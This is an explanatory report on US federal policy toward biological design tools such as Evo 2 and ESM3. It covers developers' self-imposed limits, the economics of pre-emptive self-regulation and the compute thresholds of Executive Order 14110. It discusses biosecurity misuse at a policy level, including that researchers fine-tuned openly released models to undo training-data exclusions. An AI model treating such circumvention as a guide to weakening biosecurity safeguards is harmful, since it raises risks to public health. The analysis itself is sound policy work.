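# How changing US federal policy on biological design tools affected developers' reasons to limit themselves

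## What biological design tools are and how their builders can limit them

A biological design tool is an AI model that predicts or generates biological sequences or structures, such as the order of letters in DNA or RNA, the chain of amino acids in a protein, or the shape into which that chain folds. Researchers use these models to find drug candidates, improve vaccines and engineer enzymes. Biosecurity specialists worry that somebody could also use them to make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. In October 2023, a US executive order set special reporting requirements for the largest of these models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and federal policy has since applied controls to DNA synthesis and government-funded laboratory work. Meanwhile, some developers had begun to restrict their own models, although no law required it. It is hard to judge how much that restraint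 depended on federal policy without knowing what the tools do, who builds them, what developers lose by restricting them and how binding each kind of federal rule is.

### From a sequence to an enzyme

Lysozyme, an enzyme in egg white and human tears that breaks open the walls of bacteria, is a harmless example of what biological design tools can design. It is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common types, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. ProGen, a model from the software company Salesforce, was trained on a very large collection of such strings to learn which letters tend to occur together and in what order. The user supplies a tag for a protein family, and the model generates a new string one letter at a time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that when researchers made some of the proposed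 lysozymes in the laboratory, the enzymes worked about as well as natural ones, although as little as 31 per cent of the sequence matched a natural protein.

Other tools have different inputs and outputs. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence. With RFdiffusion, from the University of Washington, the user specifies a target for the protein to bind or an active site for it to hold in place, and the model generates a structure to fit. Smaller models score how a single mutation will affect a protein. Evo 2 works on DNA and was trained on about nine trillion base pairs from all domains of life. Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3 are biological foundation models, which are large tools that are trained on very many sequences and that users can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

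Sandbrink (2023) introduced the term "biological design tool" in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* to distinguish these systems from large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT. A chatbot learns mainly from text and replies in text, for example by explaining a published method or suggesting why an experiment failed. A design tool typically takes in a sequence or structure and returns another. Chatbot developers rely heavily on training the model to decline dangerous requests. Chan and colleagues point out that this technique transfers poorly to biological models, which have no representation of the user's intent and usually receive no request in words that they could refuse. Their builders therefore have to limit the training data, the finished model or who may use it.

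Design tools can also be far cheaper to make than large language models. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) estimated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-folding model, took four weeks on eight graphics processors and cost about $10,000. GPT-4 reportedly cost $63 million. Some biological foundation models need much more computing than RoseTTAFold did, but an ordinary university laboratory can afford to make a capable specialised tool.

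For users, the distinction between general models and biological design tools has started to blur. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for the leading AI companies, cites evaluations in which agents built on general models could already select and operate several biological tools. A person who cannot prepare the inputs for a design tool may soon be able to ask an agent to do it.

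### The misuse concern and the laboratory

Sandbrink expected chatbots mainly to increase the number of people who could attempt something harmful, and design tools to increase the worst harm that a skilled group could do. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) was more restrained. It found that existing tools could redesign toxins, with effects likely to stay local, and that none could design a virus from scratch. The second finding is now out of date, because researchers have since used the Evo models to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting phages were viable. However, the researchers started from a small and well-studied phage, and Chan and colleagues know of no published study that has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to a working organism.

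Someone must still order or make the DNA for any such design, put it into a living system and test whether the product does what the model predicted, and often it does not. The National Academies committee held that the risk becomes real only when someone produces a biological agent. At a workshop in January 2025, several protein designers went further and argued that a model's output is not itself a hazard. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, accepts that a design must become physical to cause harm, but expects better models to reduce the number of candidates that need testing, and would rather catch a threat at the design stage than after it has been made.

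The two sides disagree mostly about how long laboratory work will remain a serious obstacle, and the evidence so far supports the designers' view of present conditions. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study in which 153 participants attempted laboratory tasks of the kind used in virus work. Access to mid-2025 chatbots did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks. In a separate 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Neither study tested biological design tools, and both used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

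People who regard the laboratory as the bottleneck have good reason to prefer synthesis screening, in which suppliers of synthetic DNA check orders and customers before shipping. Sandbrink also favoured mandatory screening, alongside testing of the models. So a government may control synthesis without having concluded that the models are harmless.

### Who builds the tools

Four kinds of organisation do most of the work:

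- Venture-funded companies, such as EvolutionaryScale, the start-up that released ESM3.
- Large technology firms, such as Google DeepMind with AlphaFold.
- Non-profit institutes, such as the Arc Institute in California, which led the work on Evo 2.
- University groups, such as the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, home of RFdiffusion.

Federal research agencies mainly fund science that has no commercial buyer, most of which is done in universities. A university group typically depends on federal grants for salaries and equipment. A start-up can build a model with its investors' capital, and a large technology firm with its revenue, without applying for a grant. Non-profit institutes fall in between, because private donors may cover an institute's own costs while its university partners hold federal grants. A funding condition is a requirement that binds only those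 who accept federal money, so it will apply to most university groups but may not apply to a company at all.

Because developers are so scattered, the field is also hard to oversee by any other means. When the White House sought voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in 2023, it began with seven. Moulange and colleagues note that no comparable shortlist exists for design tools, whose developers work in many countries and often lack both the money and the expertise for elaborate safeguards.

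### Limits that a builder can choose

A self-imposed limit is a restriction that a developer adopts without legal compulsion. The earliest place to apply one is the training data. In data exclusion, the developer leaves out chosen sequences, usually those of certain viruses or toxins, hoping that the model will perform badly on them. The makers of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. EvolutionaryScale removed viral and other potentially worrying proteins from the data for ESM3-open, the version it gave away. Rivera reports that general performance barely declined in either case, while ESM3-open became markedly worse at predicting the fitness of viral variants. Data exclusion is meant to cause this loss, but the loss also hinders vaccine researchers, who need the same predictions.

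Data exclusion takes the builder little effort but is weak by itself. Soon after Evo's release, other researchers fine-tuned it on the excluded viral genomes, meaning they trained the finished model further on that data. A later team fine-tuned Evo 2 on data from 110 human-infecting viruses. According to Chan and colleagues, this gave the model a modest ability to identify immune-evading variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Neither team needed the developer's permission, because both models were openly available.

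Developers can keep others from altering a model by withholding its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model, change it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) stresses that a developer cannot take back a model once all its parts are public. But withholding the weights hinders science considerably, because outsiders cannot adapt the model to their own problems or properly check its makers' claims. Most journals and many funders also require authors to share data and tools openly. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without its code, a group of researchers protested in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had not seen the code, and that others would waste effort rebuilding the model. The company has since let academic users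 download the weights.

Withholding a model can also benefit a company commercially by protecting its product from competitors. Carter and Butchello found in their interviews that biosecurity was often only one of several considerations, alongside licensing terms and commercial interest. A closed model is therefore poor evidence that its owner feared misuse or regulation.

Managed access is a middle course in which the developer offers the model only to vetted users or through a controlled service. Often the model stays on the developer's servers and users send queries to it, so the developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Carter and Butchello propose four levels of risk. They place a model that predicts whether two proteins will interact at the lowest level and say it should be open to everyone. At the highest level is a model trained on the genomes of dangerous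 pathogens and checked against new experiments. Anyone wanting the full version would have to show that a specific project needs it. A broad foundation model without experimental validation is at the second-lowest level, so in this scheme size alone does not make a model dangerous.

Developers who manage access must pay for servers, legal fees for licences, and staff to verify each applicant. National laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they could cover these costs, but smaller organisations were much less sure. Rivera considers the costs prohibitive for most academic groups and doubts that a protein designer can tell a trustworthy customer from an untrustworthy one. He concludes that managed access is not the right control for current tools, though he wants public infrastructure ready for riskier ones. As a partial answer, *Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes relying on the checks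 that universities and companies already make when they hire and supervise researchers. It argues that most designs are of no use without a laboratory, and that access to a laboratory usually requires an institution. The scheme would save money, but it would also favour established institutions over newer and poorer ones, a bias that already troubles those who vet buyers of synthetic DNA.

Developers can also test a model before release by measuring how well it performs tasks that would help an attacker and by asking outsiders to try to defeat its safeguards. Knowing what to test for is difficult. Rivera found little shared understanding of how anyone would misuse a design tool, and suggested that CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the Department of Commerce, should help define the capabilities that matter. Many builders have no biosecurity specialist to consult. RAND's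 *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a planned calculator that developers could use to assess their own models. In an earlier index, RAND and a British partner rated 13 of 57 leading tools as a high concern. Testing takes time and expertise, and it restrains developers only if they are prepared to delay or change a release because of the results.

### How firmly federal instruments bind

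A developer trying to anticipate regulation has to consider the form of a federal action as well as its content. These are the main instruments, from the greatest legal force to the least.

| Instrument | Who makes it and whom it binds | What it takes to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress passes it, normally with the president's signature; it can bind any person or company | Congress must pass another law, which the president can veto |
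| Regulation | An agency writes it under a power that a statute grants; it binds everyone within its terms | The agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court can review |
| Executive order | The president directs federal agencies; it reaches private firms only through powers that the law already provides | A president can revoke it in a day |
| Funding condition | An agency attaches it to grants or contracts; it binds those who take the money | The agency can change the terms of new awards, unless a statute fixes them |
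| Guidance | An agency publishes advice or its reading of the rules; it binds nobody by itself | The agency can withdraw it, usually without taking comments |
| Voluntary agreement | Companies promise the government to follow a practice, usually with no legal penalty for a breach | Either side can walk away |

The upper rows are nearly empty for design tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance. It finds no overarching biosafety and biosecurity statute with enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain pathogens and toxins. It also finds no statute that gives an agency broad authority over AI. Export regulations cover some sensitive software and information, but in 2023 Moulange and colleagues interpreted them to mean that the Department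 of Commerce exempted most software that its developers had posted publicly online. An export control with this exemption gives a cautious developer no reason to withhold a model, and might give them a reason to publish it.

A rule's legal force is also a poor predictor of how much it will affect a developer. Losing a grant can close a university laboratory, but a company without federal money can ignore the same condition. The instruments also depend on one another. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) has written research policies because an executive order required it to, and agencies then apply such policies to the work they fund. The requirement that recipients of federal life-science money buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers is also a White House policy, so a later administration could replace it without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research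 Service lists writing these policies into law as one option for legislators.

If an agency finishes a regulation under an executive order and has statutory authority for it, the regulation stays in force after a president revokes the order, until the agency formally repeals it. A draft regulation has no such protection, so for a developer in 2023 or 2024, the likelihood of a lasting duty depended a good deal on whether the agencies would finish their regulations before a new president took office.

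## Why a firm limits itself before a rule arrives

A developer that expects a rule may restrict its model before the government acts. It may hope that officials will then see no need for the rule, expect compliance to cost more later, or want the eventual rule to resemble its own practice. Economists developed the theory of such pre-emptive self-regulation largely to explain why some polluting companies cut emissions further than the law required, and most of the evidence also concerns pollution. In that literature, "abatement" means the amount of pollution a firm removes. The equivalent for a biological design tool would be a self-imposed limit such as data exclusion or managed access.

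Firms also restrain themselves for non-political reasons. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, mention consumers who favour clean products, employees who care how their company behaves, and investors. To separate these motives from political ones, they count as self-regulation only what a firm does beyond the steps that pay for themselves in the market. By that measure, a company that withholds a model's weights purely to protect its product has not regulated itself.

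### Avoiding the rule

Restricting a model to avoid a federal rule saves a company money only if it lowers the chance of the rule by enough percentage points. Suppose the restriction would cost $1 million and the rule would cost $10 million. Cutting the chance of a rule from 30 per cent to 15 per cent would save an expected $1.5 million, for an expected net gain of $500,000. Cutting it from 4 per cent to 2 per cent would also halve the risk but save only $200,000, for an expected net loss of $800,000. At these costs, the restriction has to lower the chance by more than ten percentage points to be worthwhile. A company that puts the chance of a rule below 10 per cent would therefore not pay for the restriction even if it were certain to prevent the rule.

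The example assumes that restraint lowers the chance of a rule. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explained why it might. People who want a rule will organise and campaign for it only if they expect to gain more than they spend. An industry can prevent a campaign by giving its critics part of what they want in advance, so that what is left to win no longer justifies the expense. In the standard theory of competition, an established firm similarly keeps a newcomer out of its market by making entry less profitable. Maxwell and colleagues also set out conditions under which everybody gains, because the early concession avoids the expense of a political fight.

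*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) gives a simple model of pre-emption. An industry first chooses an amount of voluntary abatement, *V*, which costs it *V*² and which it cannot later undo. An environmental group then decides whether to spend *k* on a campaign. If it does, a regulator proposes the level of abatement that best balances benefits against costs, which is ½ in the model's units, and the proposal passes with probability *p*. The group expects to gain *p* × (½ − *V*) from campaigning, so the industry can deter the campaign by choosing *V* = ½ − *k*/*p*, at a cost of (½ − *k*/*p*)². If the industry does nothing and the group campaigns, the industry's expected cost is *p*/4. The industry therefore pre-empts when (½ − *k*/*p*)² is less than *p*/4.

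The results are easier to follow with numbers. The table applies these formulas to an invented campaign cost of 0.05.

| Chance that a proposal passes | Abatement that keeps the group out | Cost of that abatement | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing, since a campaign would not be worthwhile |
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | Pre-empts with a small concession |
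| 50% | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | Takes its chances |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Pre-empts with a large concession |

When the chance of a rule is 15 per cent, the group has so little to hope for that a small concession satisfies it. At 90 per cent, the industry will almost certainly have to abate anyway, and the group will accept slightly less abatement to avoid the expense of a campaign. Between about 17 and 75 per cent, a concession large enough to satisfy the group costs the industry more than the risk it removes. This range shrinks as campaigning becomes more expensive, and disappears once the cost of a campaign, *k*, exceeds about 0.074. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that a likelier rule can produce either more or less self-regulation, contrary to the prevailing view that firms respond only to strong and credible threats.

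They then suppose that the industry does not know what a campaign would cost the group and can only assign odds to a low, a middle and a high figure. If the three figures are close together, none is much more likely than the others, and a proposal would probably pass, an industry that acts pre-emptively at all will do enough to deter a campaign even at the lowest cost. An industry that is less sure of its opponents' costs may therefore do more to placate them.

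Fleckinger and Glachant model the regulator instead of the campaigners. The regulator has to gather evidence and argue the case for a rule, and the more effort it makes, the more likely the rule becomes. It stops when the rule would add too little to what the firm already does to justify more effort. A firm that limits itself leaves less for the rule to add, so the regulator tries less hard. This model fits biological design tools better than a model of a contest over legislation, because the rules their developers had most reason to expect in 2023 and 2024 would have come from executive agencies. However, the regulator promises nothing in return, so a developer may limit itself and still get the rule.

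A firm that wants such a promise can negotiate one. Segerson and Miceli modelled agreements between a regulator and a polluter under the threat of legislation in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). According to Fleckinger and Glachant, the 1998 version assumes that neither side can change the probability of legislation. For a single firm, Segerson and Miceli found that there is always an agreement that benefits both sides, and that it generally requires more abatement when legislation is more likely. For example, if costs rise with the square of abatement, a firm that faces a 25 per cent chance of a full rule would agree to as much as half of what the rule would require, because half the abatement costs a quarter as much. When there are several firms, each benefits from its rivals' restraint and is tempted to leave the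 cost to them, but Dawson and Segerson found in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2000) that some would still take part.

Most of these models treat the industry as a single decision-maker. Chemical companies had a trade association that could speak and act for most of them, whereas the developers of biological design tools are scattered and have no such body. One university laboratory that leaves viral genomes out of its training data will hardly change the odds of a federal rule, let alone by ten percentage points. The wish to avoid a rule could therefore plausibly motivate a leading company or a large group of developers acting together, but it does little to explain why a small laboratory would limit itself alone. Academic groups also do not maximise profit. For them, restraint mostly means fewer users and citations, while a rule might delay a project or lead to the loss of a grant.

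### Preparing for the rule, or waiting

A developer can benefit from preparing early even if it influences nobody. Suppose, in another invented case, that building a system to vet users costs $1 million now, but that waiting for the rule, then building the system in a hurry while service is suspended, would cost $5 million in total. The expected cost of waiting is $5 million multiplied by the chance of a rule. The two options cost the same if that chance is 20 per cent, and preparing early costs less if it is higher.

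The developer also has to guess what the rule will require. If its system has only an even chance of satisfying the eventual rule, the threshold doubles to 40 per cent, because half the time it would have to pay the $5 million anyway. A published draft can therefore encourage developers to prepare, even if it doesn't make the rule more likely, because it shows them what to build. By the same reasoning, a rule that requires only reports to the government gives a developer a reason to keep good records but little reason to exclude data or withhold weights, unless the developer expects stricter duties to follow.

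The simple threshold also doesn't account for the possibility of learning more before deciding. Suppose an election will either raise the chance of a rule to 60 per cent or reduce it to zero, with equal odds. The chance today is then 30 per cent, which is above the original threshold and so favours preparing now, for $1 million. But if the developer can wait for the result and still prepare in time for $1.5 million, it will spend that sum only half the time, for an average of $750,000. Economists call the $250,000 saving the option value of waiting. Lyon and Maxwell's model excludes it because the industry must make a single, irreversible decision at the start. That omission matters for a policy that a new president could reverse, since developers knew when they would learn more.

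Waiting is most valuable when the alternative is hard to undo, such as publishing a model's weights. A developer unsure about future rules may therefore delay an open release, which looks like restraint although the developer has only postponed its choice. Excluding sequences from the training data is more of a commitment, because adding them back requires further training. Managed access falls between the two, because the developer can end it at any time but cannot recover the money spent building it.

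### Shaping the rule and binding rivals

Some firms prefer to be regulated, provided the rule suits them. Thomas Lyon, one of the economists who did the work on pre-emption, gave the example of the chemical company DuPont in "Green Firms Bearing Gifts" (*Regulation*, 2003). DuPont led the world in producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, but its patents had expired and margins were low. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 called for a 50 per cent cut in production by 1999. After new evidence of damage appeared in March 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs altogether by 1999, and in June 1990 the parties to the protocol agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000. DuPont was well ahead in developing substitutes and gained more from the phase-out than any other company.

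In Lyon's account, DuPont's pledge worked because it gave governments evidence about the cost of a phase-out, which they otherwise had to guess. A producer willing to attempt one voluntarily was more believable than a lobbyist. A developer of biological models could do the same by excluding data or vetting users and showing that its model remained useful. Officials would learn that the measure was practical, and if they required it, competitors without the staff or software to copy it would suffer most. A developer acting purely out of concern about misuse would give officials equally useful information, so its motive can't be inferred from the effect on rivals alone.

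A firm may also want credit for what it has already done. Lyon describes how an executive of the aluminium company Alcoa explained at a conference why the firm had testified in favour of mandatory climate legislation. Alcoa had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 22.5 per cent from their 1990 level, and it wanted any law that distributed emission permits to take past cuts into account. A firm in this position is worse off when regulation becomes less likely, because its investment pays off only if the rule arrives.

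Other firms offer a modest pledge to prevent a stricter rule. Lyon points out that coordinated self-regulation can persuade politicians and the public that an industry has already dealt with its worst problems. He does not think this is generally harmful. In the theory he developed with Maxwell and Hackett, citizens who find the pledge inadequate still have their money and can campaign. Fleckinger and Glachant, however, find that self-regulation benefits the public if the regulator's only alternative is a mandatory rule, but harms it if the regulator then settles for a voluntary agreement, because the firm's earlier action has weakened the threat that gave the regulator its bargaining power. This result depends on the regulator's ability to change the odds of a rule. When Fleckinger and Glachant instead fix the odds and let the regulator influence the rule's strictness, self-regulation makes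 the public neither better nor worse off.

Governments can weaken a firm's incentive to limit itself. Lyon argues that an industry has more reason to fight a proposed rule, and less reason to restrain itself beforehand, if it expects the government to offer a voluntary programme with technical help and good publicity once the rule is defeated. He also observes that US agencies tend to create such programmes when political resistance has ruled out anything stronger. A developer's decision to join one is therefore weak evidence that it feared regulation.

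### Evidence from polluting industries

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They had no direct measure of how likely new regulation was, so they used membership of conservation groups, reasoning that a larger membership makes a political campaign easier. Growth in membership led firms to reduce their releases, as the theory predicts. But where conservation groups are growing, customers, employees and juries may also be losing patience with polluters, and a firm could be responding to them. *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, a summary from Boston College, similarly reports that the threat of regulation reduced emissions significantly, while voluntary commitments had little effect.

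The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is harder to reconcile with the view that a threat produces real restraint. After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, a survey by the Chemical Manufacturers Association found that Americans trusted chemical companies about as little as they trusted tobacco and nuclear power firms. The association started the programme in 1989 in response to public hostility, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Members had to commit to its principles and codes of practice on health, safety and the environment. Lyon counts forestalling government intervention among the programme's main purposes, and a former president of the association called it "the industry's franchise to operate".

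King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the programme and found that the evidence favoured critics of industry codes, who expected firms to take the benefit of the label without doing the work. Supporters had expected membership to gradually make good practice the norm. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions, even in a powerful association. Lenox's later paper gives two of the reasons. One is adverse selection, in which the firms most eager to join are those with the most to hide. The other is moral hazard, in which a firm that has joined slackens because nobody is checking.

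The programme's record later improved. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King reports that its members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing the toxic chemicals they generated. He also cites research suggesting that the programme raised chemical companies' share prices by easing public concern. This finding helps explain why an industry would keep such a programme going whether or not its members were reducing pollution. For biological models, a signed pledge should not count as a limit until someone has checked what developers do with their data, weights and users.

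Lyon doubts that savings or customer demand explain much voluntary restraint. He cites a project in which the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, helped Dow Chemical cut toxic emissions at its plant in Midland, Michigan, by 37 per cent while saving $5.6 million a year. The group then approached 65 other firms, and none agreed to a similar project. Those firms may have objected to having an environmental group inside their plants rather than to cutting pollution, but the episode suggests that firms may not adopt a restraint on their own even when it is cheap or profitable.

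Even a sound statistical link between threats and restraint would not rule out other political motives. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied the Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary 33/50 programme for toxic chemicals, list several, including the hope of fewer inspections and enforcement actions. That hope may have motivated chemical plants, but it depends on an agency already inspecting the firm, and few developers of biological design tools face inspections of their models. The pollution studies would also be hard to repeat for these developers. Researchers can measure chemical releases from year to year, but they have no comparable data on the sequences developers leave out or the users they turn away.

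### When the threat recedes

US climate policy offers a partial precedent for a government withdrawing a threat to regulate. In early 1993 the Clinton administration floated several energy taxes. It gave them up by June after fierce resistance, and later that year announced a plan built on subsidies and voluntary programmes. George W. Bush spoke favourably of regulating carbon dioxide while campaigning for president, then dropped the idea once in office. Even so, Alcoa, BP Amoco, Dow, DuPont and Ford pledged to cut their emissions, and 28 large companies founded the Chicago Climate Exchange, promising to cut theirs by 2006 to 4 per cent below their 1998 to 2001 average.

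Lyon explained these pledges in two ways within about a year. In his *Regulation* article, he found it hard to see them as attempts to prevent regulation, since most energy-intensive industries were divided over whether they wanted any. He thought individual firms were seeking an advantage over competitors, and that multinationals were preparing for the Kyoto Protocol in countries that had signed it, which would give them a head start if the United States followed. In the 2004 paper, he and Maxwell used the same activity to illustrate how firms might try to pre-empt a distant and uncertain threat. The pledges fit both explanations, so we can't tell which motive firms had from their continued restraint after Washington retreated.

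These motives lead to different predictions about what a firm will do next. A developer that limited itself to avoid a federal rule should stop adopting new limits once the rule becomes very unlikely. If the chance of a rule falls only part of the way, in Lyon and Maxwell's model an industry that made no concession at 50 per cent can make a small one at 15 per cent. A developer that was preparing for compliance should stop when the chance drops below its threshold, unless a state or foreign government is likely to impose a similar duty or the developer expects a later administration to revive the old one. A developer that hoped to shape the rule may start lobbying for a new one, particularly if it has already paid for measures that its competitors lack.

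A company may also sensibly keep a limit that it would no longer adopt, because keeping a system can cost less than building one. Suppose the company in the earlier example built its $1 million vetting system while a rule seemed likely, and the chance of the rule then fell to 2 per cent. Having the system ready would still save $5 million if the rule did arrive, so it is worth $100,000 in expectation. That is too little to justify building the system, but a company that already has it should keep it as long as the remaining upkeep costs less than $100,000. The $1 million already spent doesn't affect this decision.

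How long a limit lasts probably depends on how hard it is to maintain and to remove. Excluding data from training requires no upkeep, and reversing it takes further training, so this limit will probably last as long as the model does. Managed access requires paying for staff and servers every year, so a developer short of money has reason to drop it early. Model weights are easy to keep private, but the developer can publish them in an afternoon if it would rather have the users and the scientific credit. Testing has to be repeated for each new model, so a developer that tested only because it expected a rule could stop at its next release.

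A developer's next model is better evidence of why it limits itself than its existing one, because training a successor means deciding again which sequences to include, whether to release the weights and how much testing to pay for. If the developer drops a limit at that point, the reason may be that regulation is no longer a threat, though competition or a change in scientific opinion could have the same effect. If it keeps the limit when no rule is expected at home or abroad, its reasons are probably concern about misuse, its reputation or the commercial value of a closed model.

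## October 2023: the reporting trigger for biological-sequence models

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, covers subjects from immigration to the labelling of AI-generated images. Its special threshold for biological models takes up only half a sentence, and to work out what it required, a developer had to read it together with the definition in section 3(k), the reporting duty in section 4.2 and the request for further recommendations in section 4.4(a).

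### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a) instructed the Secretary of Commerce to start requiring reports within 90 days, by 28 January 2024. Developers did not have to report anything until the Commerce Department acted on that instruction. The order relies on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, but it cites the Act as a whole and does not name the particular power that would support a reporting duty.

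The reporting duty covered companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". Under section 3(k), a dual-use foundation model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (learned numerical weights) and works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The definition's first example is a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to design or obtain biological and other weapons of mass destruction. This example fits a chatbot better than a biological design tool, which mostly helps people who already have some skill, but the list of examples is open-ended.

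A company in this position would have to give the government three kinds of information, and keep it up to date:

- Its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers.
- Who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company guarded them.
- The results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done in response.

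The second item makes most sense for a company that keeps its model weights private, which was unusual in biology. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a January 2024 survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the vast majority of nearly a hundred models had code and weights free to download. Section 4.2 did not forbid such releases, so a company could report its security measures and then publish the model.

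### Two thresholds, a thousand times apart

Section 4.2(b) left it to the Secretary of Commerce to define which models were large enough to report. Until the department did so, companies would have to report any model whose training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, exceeded 10²⁶. The biological-sequence trigger was a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data".

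Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common training chip, would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full theoretical speed. In practice, chips run much slower. At 30 per cent of full speed, 100 A100s would take about four months to reach the biological threshold, and 100,000 would take the same time to reach the general one.

Officials did explain the general figure. The administration wanted to capture future systems and leave out existing ones, according to Paul Scharre in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), annotations on the order from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Leaked information suggested that training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

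The order gives no reason for setting the biological threshold at 10²³, and officials spoke about biology only in general terms. In May 2024, White House homeland security adviser Liz Sherwood-Randall called for building safety into AI-driven biotechnology as it developed (*Remarks by Dr. Liz Sherwood-Randall, Assistant to the President for Homeland Security*, 2024). Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to Biden, later recalled that the administration had been "very alert" to the biological uses of AI, according to AlterNet.

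Outside analysts gave reasons for a separate threshold, but those reasons don't determine how low it should be. Tim Fist, also of CNAS, thought that narrow biological models were a clear way to cause harm in the near term, and gave the example of running a drug-discovery system in reverse. The trigger would probably have missed such a system, because models that design small-molecule drugs learn mostly from chemical data. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that design tools could raise the "ceiling" of harm, as Sandbrink had argued.

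Differences in size account for part of the gap. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, which would put an equivalent threshold at 10²⁴ operations. The remaining factor of ten may reflect the models that existed in 2023. Training the largest version of ESM-2, Meta's protein model, took slightly less than 10²³ operations, and the drafters may have set the threshold just above it, as they had set the general threshold above GPT-4. This is a guess from the numbers. If so, they overlooked or disregarded xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model that had already used six times the threshold. The general threshold was five times GPT-4's training compute. The same margin above xTrimoPGLM would have put the biological threshold at 3 × 10²⁴, which neither ESM3 nor Evo 2 would have reached.

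### Estimating a model's compute

Developers often don't publish a count of operations, so analysts estimate one. Biological models process data as tokens, which are usually single amino acids or DNA letters. For each token in training, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token counts again each time it is repeated in training.

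*xTrimoPGLM* (2024), by developers from Tsinghua University and the biotechnology company BioMap Research, reports that the xTrimoPGLM model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10²³ operations, matching Epoch AI's figure. The hardware provides a rough check on this estimate. The developers ran 768 A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023, which at full theoretical speed would have performed 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The estimate implies that the chips averaged about 18 per cent of that speed, which is low but plausible for a run of more than five months.

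*Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* reports that the ESM-2 models processed nearly 1 trillion tokens, in 45 passes through a dataset of about 20 billion. At that count, training the largest version, with 15 billion parameters, took between 8 × 10²² and 9 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI stated only that it took 10²² or more.

Repeated tokens matter when estimating ESM3's training compute. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion unique tokens, for which the formula gives 4.5 × 10²³ operations. EvolutionaryScale reports 1.07 × 10²⁴, more than twice as many. The two figures agree if training processed about 1.8 trillion tokens in total, using each unique token a little over twice on average.

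Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a later survey of 1,196 models, lists the largest Evo 2 at 40 billion parameters. Training it on about nine trillion DNA letters would take 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. It would cross the biological threshold after about 0.42 trillion letters, less than a twentieth of the way through.

| Model (largest version) | Parameters | Tokens processed | Estimated training compute | Multiple of the 10²³ threshold |
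|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 15 billion | Nearly 1 trillion | Just under 9 × 10²² | 0.9 |
| xTrimoPGLM | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 6 |
| ESM3 | 98 billion | About 1.8 trillion, inferred from the developer's compute figure | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 11 |
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | About 9 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22 |

The formula suits models that use every parameter on every token, but biological models vary much more in design than language models do. Epoch AI found compute figures for only a small share of the models in its later survey. The order did not specify how to calculate compute. The choice of method hardly matters for Evo 2, but a slightly different one could have put ESM-2 on the other side of the threshold.

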